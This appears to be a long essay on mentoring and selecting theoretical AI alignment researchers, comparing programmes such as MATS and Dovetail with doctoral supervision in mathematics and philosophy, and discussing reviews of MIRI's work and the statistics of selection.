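A student can also change topics while keeping her mentor's framing. If she moves from cleaning robots to chatbots but still asks how to stop the system from seizing its reward, she has kept the assumption behind the question. These studies are therefore decent evidence that a student can do well without staying close to her mentor's subject, but much weaker evidence about whether she will notice what she has inherited.

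### What is worth inheriting

Ma and colleagues' results also suggest that having a good mentor helps a great deal, and Ryan Kidd, a director of MATS, has defended mentoring on similar grounds. If nobody absorbs what experts know, the field fills with naive and overconfident opinions, and newcomers repeat one another's basic mistakes. But established approaches go unquestioned if everyone defers to experts. MATS treated the failure to learn from experts as the more basic danger and kept mentors at the centre of the programme. To limit deference, it relied on debates with peers and set aside time for students to examine their assumptions.

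The ELK contest supports the claim about repeated mistakes, because ARC had already considered most of the approaches that entrants tried. A student who learns in an afternoon why penalising late results fails doesn't have to spend a month working it out herself.

Originality may be a poor target anyway. One critic of Shimi thought that, with so few people and so little time, the field should develop perhaps five to seven conceptual approaches, or even fewer, and apply them together. After running Refine, Shimi came to doubt its goal of producing researchers with new agendas, writing that this leaves the next generation to work out what would solve alignment.

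The defence of inheriting a mentor's framings is strongest when the student can check what she inherits. If her mentor tells her that the late-results penalty fails, she can work through the rigged-camera example herself, so she loses nothing by inheriting the result. The claim that "trained systems want reward" came with no such example, and didn't seem to need one. A mentor saves his students years by passing on results with their reasons, but not by passing on assumptions that nobody has given a reason for. To a student, though, these results and assumptions can sound exactly alike.

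### Remedies

The easiest remedy is for the student to write down her own view before she reads her mentor's work. One page is enough to say what she thinks the problem is and what would count as solving it. A facilitator who only asks for examples can help her write it. The page will still contain other people's ideas, since a student can pick up the assumption about reward from a textbook before she has a mentor. But a few weeks later she can compare it with her newer writing. If she wrote in week one that a trained system "has habits", and by week five writes that it "seeks reward", she can look for the argument that changed her mind, and if she can't find one, she has probably just picked up the vocabulary.

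Having two mentors who disagree takes more resources, and Liénard and colleagues' findings support it only loosely, because the researchers they studied had years with each mentor. It also exposes only what the two disagree about. In 2021 she could have found one mentor who was hopeful about alignment and another who despaired of it, and both might have told her that the robot would want its reward. A second mentor from another field, such as someone who trains animals or studies addiction, might be more likely to ask why. In a short programme, one long conversation with such a person about the first page may be enough.

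Students may also tell another adviser about problems they wouldn't take to a mentor. Partly for this reason, MATS introduced support staff in its winter 2022–23 programme who advised students on research but didn't assess them. A student who suspects that her whole project rests on a mistake may find it easier to tell someone in that role than to tell her mentor.

Mentors can also list their assumptions. The dangerous ones are those they haven't noticed, but they can start by replacing each noun in their project description with a meaningless label such as G0034. They can also list what they know they haven't thought through. In a 2022 essay on reward, Turner wrote that starting from a pretrained language model would change the picture in ways he had not yet tried to analyse. One of the essay's main arguments later failed at that point, and a student looking for a project could have started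 there.

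## Doctoral supervision in mathematics and philosophy

Mathematicians and philosophers were training beginners to do research without experiments long before anyone worked on AI alignment. Their students usually spend several years with a supervisor, and they join a field whose members have already argued over most of the obvious ideas.

### A first problem in mathematics

A supervisor in mathematics often suggests the student's first problem, and tends to pick one close to a solved problem. Suppose a student knows that six colours are enough to colour any map on a globe so that neighbours differ, if each country is in one piece. The proof uses the fact that every such map has a country with at most five neighbours. The student sets that country aside, colours the rest in the same way, and then gives it a colour that its neighbours don't use.

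Her supervisor asks how many colours are enough for any map on the surface of a ring doughnut. She goes through the old proof and finds the one step that depends on the globe. On a doughnut, she can guarantee only that some country has at most six neighbours, so the same method needs seven colours. A real first problem is much harder, but she would still start with a proof to imitate and know when she had finished, unlike the student who was trying to define "goal".

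The supervisor also has to guess whether anyone will care about the answer. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) argues that mathematicians choose problems partly because they are assured of a "contact of minds" with an audience. Its example comes from William Thurston's early-1990s essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay away from the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it.

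Thurston thought the field still had many interesting and approachable questions. He blamed people's departure from it on his own papers, which assumed background that few readers had, and on his mistaken belief that people only wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject and get credit for theorems. If he was right, advice that the field was a dead end helped empty it while good questions remained, and alignment mentors risk giving the same kind of advice.

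### Learning what a proof is

A mathematics student can check her own proof, but first she has to learn what her field accepts as a proof. When Thurston started as a graduate student at Berkeley, he didn't really understand what a proof was. He learned from seminars, papers and other students which results people quoted without proving them. This made him suspicious, but when he asked about a result, people could explain it or send him to someone who could. Specialists also knew that some published theorems were false, which a newcomer might discover only by talking to them.

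Thurston held that mathematicians mainly produce human understanding, and that it passes best from person to person. One can think of a derivative as a slope, a speed, or what a curve looks like under a very powerful microscope. Each suggests different things to try next, but the differences start to disappear in a formal definition. Specialists can often explain a new proof to each other in minutes, because they draw, gesture and respond to what the listener finds difficult. The same proof takes an hour in a talk, and hours or days to read as a paper. The time also depends on the listener's background. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first, and the reverse was true of other parts.

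He was also defending himself, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example when they criticised speculative mathematics. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), people often forget this context when they quote him. Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that he had steered the discussion away from the written proof as the ultimate goal.

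One of Thurston's own examples supports them. In October 1993 he cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts had quickly come to believe from its main ideas, before anyone could check the details. The proof turned out to have a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed the following year. The experts were right about the theorem, but someone had to check the details to find the gap.

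### Counting mathematicians' students

Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, looked for effects of supervision in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom. They focused on 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960, and counted how many students each later trained. This is an odd measure of success, but mathematicians with more students also published more, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences had far more students than non-members.

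The researchers then built 1,000 random versions of the family tree. Each version kept everybody's graduation date and number of students but shuffled who had studied under whom. A second set of 1,000 also kept the age gaps between supervisors and students. If supervisors made no difference, the real tree should have resembled the shuffled ones, but it differed in three ways.

| Supervisor's total number of students | When the student graduated | Students the student later trained, compared with chance |
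|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | At any point in the supervisor's career | 37% more |
| 10 or more | In the first third of the supervisor's career | 29% more |
| 10 or more | In the last third of the supervisor's career | 31% fewer |

Malmgren and colleagues offer several explanations but can't tell from their data which are right. Supervisors with few students may have given each one more attention, or they may have attracted students with a gift for supervising. Popular supervisors may have attracted ambitious students early in their careers, or they may have had less time for each student later on. The number of students someone trains also isn't a direct measure of their ability to pick a good problem. The study is at most a weak reason for a beginner to prefer a mentor with time to spare over a famous one.

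### Comments in the margin

Philosophy students learn largely from other people's objections to their drafts. Suppose a student writes that to lie is to say something false in order to deceive. Her supervisor objects with a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a prisoner tells his captors that the friend they want is in a cemetery. He believes the friend is somewhere else, but the friend has moved to the cemetery. The prisoner seems to have lied, although what he said was true. The student changes "something false" to "something one believes to be false".

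When she presents the paper at a seminar, someone objects to the requirement "in order to deceive". A witness might deny doing something that everyone in court has just watched him do on film. He doesn't expect to fool anybody, but most people would say he was lying. She can reply that this isn't really a lie, or she can drop the requirement and explain how lying differs from joking without it. Either way, her supervisor will expect the next draft to put the objection as forcefully as the objector did, and then answer it. The supervisor can also point her to published papers that have tried both replies.

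Alignment mentors criticise definitions in much the same way. But this student has to defend hers in writing and in front of a group, and her opponents include people who have studied lying for decades.

### Does the training improve judgment?

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme would save 200 people, while another has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Some participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying under the first programme. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

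Participants also rated two ways of sacrificing one person to save five from a runaway boxcar, such as diverting it with a switch or pushing someone into its path. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people were more likely to judge these two acts alike if they read about the push first.

The wording and the order affected the philosophers at least as much as the other academics. Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case, but this didn't help. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or had settled opinions about them, did no better. Later studies have confirmed the order effects, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

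The participants gave quick verdicts on puzzles and didn't have to write a draft or answer an objection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention an older study in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. The training may produce that skill, or philosophy may attract people who already have it. Either way, the skill doesn't seem to stop the order of cases from affecting their reactions, which is a problem for anyone who tests definitions against cases. A mentor who considers the marble and then the ant colony might reach a different verdict in the opposite order, and would be unlikely to notice.

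The training doesn't bring philosophers to agree either. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 philosophers 100 questions, including one about Newcomb's problem. In this problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. Philosophers had debated the problem for half a century, yet about 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking only the closed one, so if either answer is correct, a large share of them are wrong.

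### Computer scientists review MIRI

In 2016, while considering a grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked it for five noteworthy results from its recent theoretical work. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed them, alongside four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Open Philanthropy concluded that most of the work was nontrivial but unimpressive, and that in total it was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

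In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the reviewers liked a paper that made a theorem prover reason about its own proofs. The outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. But both internal reviewers doubted that practical AI systems would face the problem the paper addressed.

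They agreed less about a paper on forecasting when outcomes arrive after longer and longer delays. All three reviewers thought it was a small advance. One outside reviewer believed it was the only paper to consider unlimited delays, but the other listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback and said that some of their results already covered that case. One thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to get the results and another month or two to write them up correctly, while the other thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two.

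Only one reviewer explained exactly where the main proof went wrong. The proof applied a limit that holds for any number chosen in advance to a number that depended on chance. For example, if you pick a number before tossing a coin ten times, the chance of getting exactly that many heads is at most about 25 per cent. That limit fails if you pick the number after counting the heads, because you can then match it every time.

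In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor supplied the missing steps. He had written beforehand that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. He did correctly predict that reviewers would complain about the paper ignoring standard simplifications. One asked why the paper didn't use the simplest method, giving more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that this method fails on an example in the paper where a single coin toss decides a long run of outcomes, and the forecaster sees none of them until the run ends. One lucky guess then looks like a long series of correct forecasts.

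That reply is easy to check, but the disagreement about standards was harder to settle. The reviewers wanted realistic assumptions, efficient algorithms and natural examples. One objected that an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements was hopelessly slow. Soares answered that "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable" to him, which was progress because earlier theories of ideal reasoning were not computable. He agreed that neither this paper nor the one on delays was compelling alone. He was interested in them together because one paper's method respected logical relations between statements, the other's respected observed patterns, and the simplest ways to do each were incompatible. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which later helped MIRI win a much larger grant. The reviewers were probably right that both papers were minor, but they couldn't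 have seen from either one where the work was going.

Yudkowsky rejected difficulty as a standard. In an email written before the reviews, he said that when one of MIRI's solutions looks hard, its researchers are "flailing around" in a subject they don't yet understand. He expected useful ideas to have simple cores that a reviewer would think anyone could have had. This fits Soares's remark that the result of deconfusion usually sounds obvious, but trivial ideas sound obvious too. An author who relies on simplicity as a standard has to show what the idea lets people do that they couldn't do before.

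Soares also found it very hard to pass on the mathematical intuitions behind MIRI's choice of problems. Thurston had a similar difficulty with his work on three-dimensional spaces, but he was sending notes to about 1,200 people, and some wrote back that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. MIRI had no comparable group of readers whose responses could show which explanations were failing.

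### A philosopher referees a decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should consider what would happen if its decision theory recommended each option to everyone who uses it. In Newcomb's problem, if the theory recommended taking both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen this and left the closed box empty, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box.

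*On Functional Decision Theory* presents the complaints Schwarz made as a referee of a paper on the theory, which a philosophy journal rejected. It also explains separately why he thinks the theory is wrong. Suppose that paying a blackmailer costs $1,000 and refusing costs $10,000, because the secret comes out. Blackmailers are good at reading people, so they approach 90 per cent of those who would pay and only 2 per cent of those who would refuse. People who would pay therefore lose $900 on average, compared with $200 for those who would refuse. But functional decision theory also tells people who have already received a blackmail letter to refuse, even though they lose $9,000 more by doing so. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", since they can no longer avoid being blackmailed, but admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

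He didn't hold this against the paper, because he is rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers either. He expects a paper to make a significant point, be clear, place its ideas correctly in the literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one made a significant point but met none of the other standards. It switched between two questions, what would happen if you took one box and what would happen if the theory recommended taking one box. If you can see that the box is empty, the natural answer to the first question is that you would get nothing.

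The paper also didn't explain how to reason from an impossible supposition. If the theory recommends taking one box, then supposing that it recommends taking two is like supposing that 7 is even, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood like that. Schwarz also noted that the paper omitted similar theories by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. Like a good supervisor, he suggested a repair, which was to state the theory only in terms of what it recommends, and listed the passages that would have to change.

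Defenders replied in *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, a discussion on LessWrong. One argued that Schwarz was relying on an assumption so natural that he probably didn't notice it, namely that how you got into a situation is irrelevant to what you should do now. Schwarz answered that he did believe this, found it intuitively plausible, and had seen no convincing argument against it in the paper or the reply. Another defender called the blackmail case logically impossible, because nobody blackmails someone who is certain to refuse. But a reader pointed out that the paper recommends refusing even when the blackmailer's predictions are imperfect, so the case can arise. Another reader thought it premature to blame philosophers for being rigid when the paper hadn't stated the metaphysical views this defence seemed to depend on.

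The defender was right to make the assumption explicit, and Schwarz gave no independent argument for it. But Schwarz's verdict on blackmail was not his reason for criticising the paper as a referee, so even if the defender had been entirely right about blackmail, that would not have answered his other complaints.

### What a short programme can borrow

The computer scientists and Schwarz worked in different fields but had some of the same complaints. They wanted the authors to explain their motivation, cite related work and stop claiming more than they had shown. An author can fix all this without changing their mind about alignment, and a mentor can start teaching these skills with a two-page draft in the first fortnight. The mentor can also say separately, as Schwarz did, whether the argument is well made and whether he believes its conclusion. Otherwise the student may not know whether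 he dislikes her reasoning or just her opinion. A philosopher or mathematician from outside the field could assess the argument.

A mentor in a short programme can't easily match the length of doctoral supervision. A doctoral student who meets her supervisor 40 times a year for five years has 200 meetings, compared with about ten in a short programme. The shorter programme leaves very little time to absorb what Thurston picked up from seminars and other students. It also takes a long time to find out whether supervision worked. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022) counts how many students a researcher has trained by 25 years after graduating, when advanced AI systems may already have made the question irrelevant to alignment.

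A student who works on the shutdown button also has far fewer papers to consult. The student who was defining lying could find published objections to her definition before her supervisor thought of them, but an objection that the shutdown student's mentor misses may not be written down anywhere. He can at least give her a first problem like the ones mathematicians give their students, such as changing one of the five desiderata and finding exactly where the proof that they conflict fails.

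Academic standards also don't test whether a paper helps with practical decisions, and alignment researchers need a standard that does. Philosophers can keep publishing good papers on both sides of Newcomb's problem, and a mathematician can study foliations because they are interesting. But a company that builds an AI system has to decide whether to rely on a particular shutdown mechanism. A paper can meet all of Schwarz's standards without helping with that decision, and the internal reviewers made a similar criticism of MIRI's work on the theorem prover. An alignment mentor therefore has to ask what somebody building a system would do differently if the paper were right. Supervisors in pure mathematics and most of philosophy seldom have to ask this, so their experience offers little help in judging a student's answer.

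## Judging aptitude in short programmes

An alignment mentor has to choose a student before a short programme begins and advise the student at the end whether to continue. It may take years to learn whether the student's definitions or theorems were useful, so mentors rarely find out whether they chose or advised well.

### How programmes choose

MATS accepts about 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, applicants first apply to a broad track, such as theory, and those who advance choose streams, each led by one or more mentors. Depending on the stream, they may have an interview, take a work test or send a writing sample. They can't use a language model to write any part of the application unless a particular test allows it.

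MATS's theory track is for people who can work on problems "where the right formalization is itself part of the work", and MATS would ideally like to read formal work they have already written. Abram Demski mentors a stream on when people can justifiably trust AI systems. MATS's *Abram Demski* describes an applicant's fit as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". If each skill gets a score out of ten, someone with two sixes (36) fits better than someone with a ten and a three (30). A student without mathematics would probably struggle to check proofs, and one without philosophy might not see which theorems are interesting. But the stream's essential requirements (proofs, probability and expected utility theory) are all mathematical.

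MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists the mathematical background of a strong undergraduate at a leading university as a requirement for ARC's stream, but lists the ability to do productive research without a formal problem statement only as a preference. Mentors may care just as much about that ability but not require it because they have no good test for it.

When ARC hired researchers in 2023, it gave applicants a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, a phone call and a day of interviews. In *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, it explained that the puzzles were generally easier than Olympiad problems, and that it was really looking for research ability, which was very hard to assess. It therefore also took visitors for one to three months to see how they worked, and expected to offer about half of them a permanent job.

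Dovetail, a small agent foundations group that Altair helps to lead, tests more of the work itself. Applicants for its ten-week 2026 fellowship had a 20-minute conversation, then an hour-long interview in which they and Dovetail came up with possible projects. Dovetail then paid them £200 to spend six to ten hours reading, thinking and writing a proposal. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* also includes an hour's discussion of the proposal and describes the ten weeks as an extended work trial for a post of up to a year. A proposal shows whether an applicant can turn a vague interest into a question, but part of that question may have come from the people judging it, who have just spent an hour with the applicant.

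MATS interviews can test this too, though more briefly. One applicant for summer 2024 got interview invitations from twelve mentors and offers from five, after about 31 hours of work. Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Mentors usually described a question they planned to study, asked for research ideas and then pressed for details. The applicant had read the mentors' papers closely, but later decided it would have been better to practise thinking of ideas. Machine learning experience seemed to count for much more than conceptual work, such as a survey paper on AI deception, though theory mentors might have weighed these differently. Short interviews also favour people who think of ideas quickly over those who need a week.

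### What programmes have found

*Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) describes an earlier round with 14 applicants. Altair interviewed four and accepted three, who joined someone from a previous project. Some of the other applicants didn't know enough mathematics, but some weren't interested in agent foundations, had interests too far from Altair's, or were too advanced for Altair to help. A rejection from Dovetail therefore reveals little about a person's ability.

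By mid-February 2025, the four fellows had worked about 1,000 paid hours between them. They had written four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. Altair found that bringing people up to speed took about three months, the full length of the original fellowship. The estimate in the 2026 call for applicants is six weeks for the basic concepts. Even if that is right, a mentor sees only about four weeks of work by someone who understands the problem.

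Altair also doubted their own ability to judge aptitude. Altair had not produced a result in three years of research and could not keep up with four technical projects at once, even those Altair had assigned. The fellows had mostly chosen what interested them, so each had a different project. Fewer projects would have made the fellows easier to compare, and Altair thought some would have been equally happy with another topic.

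The choice of project can also distort comparisons between students. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* announces a talk by a later fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, who extended Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models. A project like this produces a clear result if it works, but a student who spends the same weeks asking what a goal is may have nothing to show. Her mentor can't easily tell whether she is less able or chose a harder question.

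Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that MATS accepted 15 per cent of 429 applicants, though individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 per cent. The programme chose to risk rejecting strong applicants rather than admit weak ones, because nearly all its mentors would have had to take time from their own research for another student. Afterwards, the mentors thought that 77 per cent of the 56 students they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, and that 16 per cent could found a research organisation. On average, they rated the case for continued support at 8.1 out of 10.

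These are opinions about what students could do, from people who had chosen those students and spent weeks with them. For actual outcomes, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 80 per cent of alumni work in AI safety or security, but it doesn't separate theorists from the rest. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. To find out, MATS would have to admit a few people it would normally reject, without telling their mentors which ones they were.

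### People who explain badly

Wentworth says in *MATS Models* that theorists are the hardest people to recognise, especially as most of them explain things badly. This matters a great deal for selection. After two programmes, Altair was convinced that writing skill is largely independent of research skill. One mentor told Rocket and colleagues that one or two students were "hidden talents" who would have been great researchers if they had communicated better.

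All these observations are of people someone had already selected, and selection can create a misleading pattern. Suppose half of all applicants are good theorists, half explain well, and the two skills are unrelated. If a programme admits everyone with at least one of these skills, half of its good theorists will explain badly, but everyone else it admits will explain well. Its mentors will conclude that good theorists are worse at explaining, although among all applicants they explain as well as anyone else.

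Wentworth's practical point holds whether or not theorists are worse than other people at explaining their ideas. If skill at theory and skill at explaining are unrelated, a programme that turns away everyone who explains badly also turns away half of its good theorists. MATS's theory track lists clear writing as essential, and ARC's stream requires good communication. There is a reason for these requirements, since a mentor with an hour a week can't do much for an idea he doesn't understand, but they may exclude many good theorists.

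A mentor can reduce it by using the facilitator's questions in an interview. Suppose an applicant says that "a goal is a compression of behaviour", which might not mean anything. The mentor asks for an example. She says that "the cat wants the warmest spot" lets her predict where her cat will be all day, without a list of everywhere it has been. The mentor asks about a marble in a bowl. She thinks, then says that one sentence predicts the marble too, but that sentence is just physics, so she would have to compare the two kinds of description. She still hasn't explained the idea well, but she has applied it to a case she hadn't prepared. If she had answered each question with another abstract phrase, the mentor would have had less reason to think there was an idea behind the first one.

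### Olympiads and job interviews

Outside alignment, researchers have measured how well early tests predict later work. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, went with a rise of one percentage point in the chance of getting a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. Overall, 22 per cent of contestants got such a doctorate, and a score one standard deviation (11 points) higher went with a chance about 11 percentage points higher. Points on the hardest problems predicted more than points on the easier ones. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department.

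This is good evidence that a hard mathematics test helps predict later success in mathematics, even among teenagers who are all exceptionally good. It probably applies to the part of theoretical alignment research that consists of proving stated claims. It applies much less to the rest, which includes judging whether a problem is worth stating, something Olympiad contestants never have to do. Agarwal and Gaule themselves caution that research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses, whereas every Olympiad problem has a known solution and contestants have only a few hours to find it.

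They also found that contestants from low-income countries later published 34 per cent less than contestants with the same score from rich countries. A programme that relies on published work to judge applicants will therefore underrate some people who have had fewer opportunities.

The best evidence on interviews and work samples comes from ordinary jobs. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed decades of studies and found that selection methods predict performance considerably less well than people had thought. The table gives each method's average correlation with job performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The last column gives the standard deviation of that correlation between settings.

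| Method | Average correlation | Variation between settings |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| General mental ability test | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Even structured interviews, which use the same questions and scoring for everyone, account for only about 18 per cent of the differences in performance (a correlation of 0.42, squared). Some critics think the researchers corrected too little for the narrow range of people in their data, and so underrate ability tests. A newer estimate of the correlation between those tests and performance is lower still, at 0.23.

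*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds that the best methods tend to sample the job itself. It also warns that work samples and knowledge tests generally don't suit jobs that people learn after they are hired, and that its authors can't tell whether structured interviews work as well for beginners. Both warnings apply to alignment students. About 80 per cent of the studies tested people who already had the job. Employers can usually say what good performance is, but researchers in agent foundations still disagree about it. Dovetail's paid proposal comes closest to a work sample of posing a question, but nobody has measured what it predicts.

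A mentor can still copy the structure. He could write down what is wrong with a faulty definition of "goal" and what a good answer would contain, then give every applicant ten minutes to find the fault. He and a colleague could score the answers separately. If their scores differ widely, the results depend more on who is scoring than on the applicants.

### Two hundred applicants for ten places

Suppose 200 people apply for ten places with a group of theory mentors, and only ten of the applicants would go on to do valuable theoretical work. Suppose also that the mentors' test correlates 0.42 with the value of later work, as structured interviews do with job performance. A real test would probably predict less well. If test scores and later value both follow bell curves, the ten highest scorers will include only about two of the ten who would do valuable work.

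| | Would do valuable work | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 2 | 8 |
| Rejected | 8 | 182 |

The test is useful, because choosing at random would find only one such person every two rounds on average. But eight of the test's ten acceptances are mistakes, and it also wrongly rejects eight people.

The mentors will notice only the first kind of mistake, because they meet those eight students every week. Even if they followed up with everyone they turned away, they would find they had been right about 182 of 190 and might be satisfied with their judgment. Some of the eight they wrongly rejected may also have taken the rejection as proof that they lacked talent and given up, which would make the decision look correct.

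Stricter selection doesn't help much. If the mentors took only the two highest scorers, each would still have less than a one in three chance of doing valuable work. If they could give the top 50 a short trial, it would include about six of the ten. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, did something similar for winter 2023–24. He took 30 people into a remote training phase and kept ten, mainly based on a research sprint they did in pairs. A two-week sprint can produce an experimental result, but it would show less about a theorist, who might spend both weeks finding out that the question was badly posed.

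### After ten weeks

By the end of a programme, the mentor knows far more about a student than any interview could show, but he may still know little about her future as a theorist. Suppose that 20 of every 100 accepted students would eventually do valuable work, as in the example, and that half of those 20 produce something impressive within ten weeks, as do 8 of the other 80. Then 82 students produce nothing impressive, including ten who would have done valuable work. A student with nothing to show therefore has about a one in eight chance of doing valuable work, down from one in five, which is far too small a drop to conclude that she can't do it.

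MATS is much less selective at this stage. In recent cohorts it accepted about 80 per cent of applicants for a 6–12 month extension, although the least promising students may not have applied. In 2024, it considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade alumni had given the student's research plan, and whether an outside funder had supported the work. It makes sense to use several judges, because a mentor who disliked a student's question may underrate the answer.

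Some useful signs of aptitude don't depend on results. Seven MATS mentors told an interviewer what had distinguished their most promising students, mostly in the 2022 programmes. They often mentioned staying curious when a direction failed, and knowing what to do when stuck, such as reading something related or asking another student. They also valued students who could say briefly what they had done and what was blocking them. Most of these are habits that people can learn, though newcomers tend to worry about not being geniuses. The mentors were remembering students they already admired, so they may have overstated their strengths.

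In conceptual work, a mentor can also track who finds the mistakes. In the first week, the mentor had to show the student who was defining "goal" that the marble was a counterexample. If by the eighth week the student brings a definition, a counterexample he found himself and the clause it refutes, he has learned something that will be useful on any problem. If his definitions still fail on the first ordinary object in the room, that is a bad sign. The mentor should compare the student with how he was in the first week rather than with other students, who may have had better schooling.

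Altair has fellows write explanations of known results, partly so that they see exactly where their understanding stops. The mentor can see this too, by checking the explanation against the published proof. To judge whether a student can pose questions, the mentor might give her a theorem and ask for three things it doesn't settle, then repeat this with another theorem a month later. A student who first asks about bigger numbers or more dimensions, and later asks whether the assumptions hold for any system people build, is getting better at posing questions, which is half of the work and isn't covered by mathematics tests.

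The mentor can't tell from any of this whether a student's questions will turn out to matter. He can at least learn something about his own judgment by writing down in the third week what he expects from each student by the tenth, then comparing his predictions with the results.

### Saying no

A mentor who has watched someone for ten weeks can't support the claim "You aren't cut out for theory", because it is a prediction about decades of work. He can say what he saw and what he will do about it. For example, he might tell a student that she proved both lemmas he set within days, but that none of her own three questions held up when he asked for an example, and she hadn't noticed the problem beforehand. He might then say that he won't recommend her for the extension. He might add that he has seen her try only one topic, which he chose, and that he couldn't follow part of her last draft,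 so another researcher should read it before she gives the idea up.

He should also tell her how likely he thinks she is to succeed, because she may be about to turn down a job. If he thinks her chance is one in eight, saying "it's hard to tell at this stage" would be true but misleading. He can add that he would have said one in five on the day he accepted her, so she knows how much of his doubt is about her and how much is about the work. If she wants to continue anyway, they can agree on something she could do in the next three months that would change his mind, such as bringing a different mentor a question that holds up when she tries it on a few examples.
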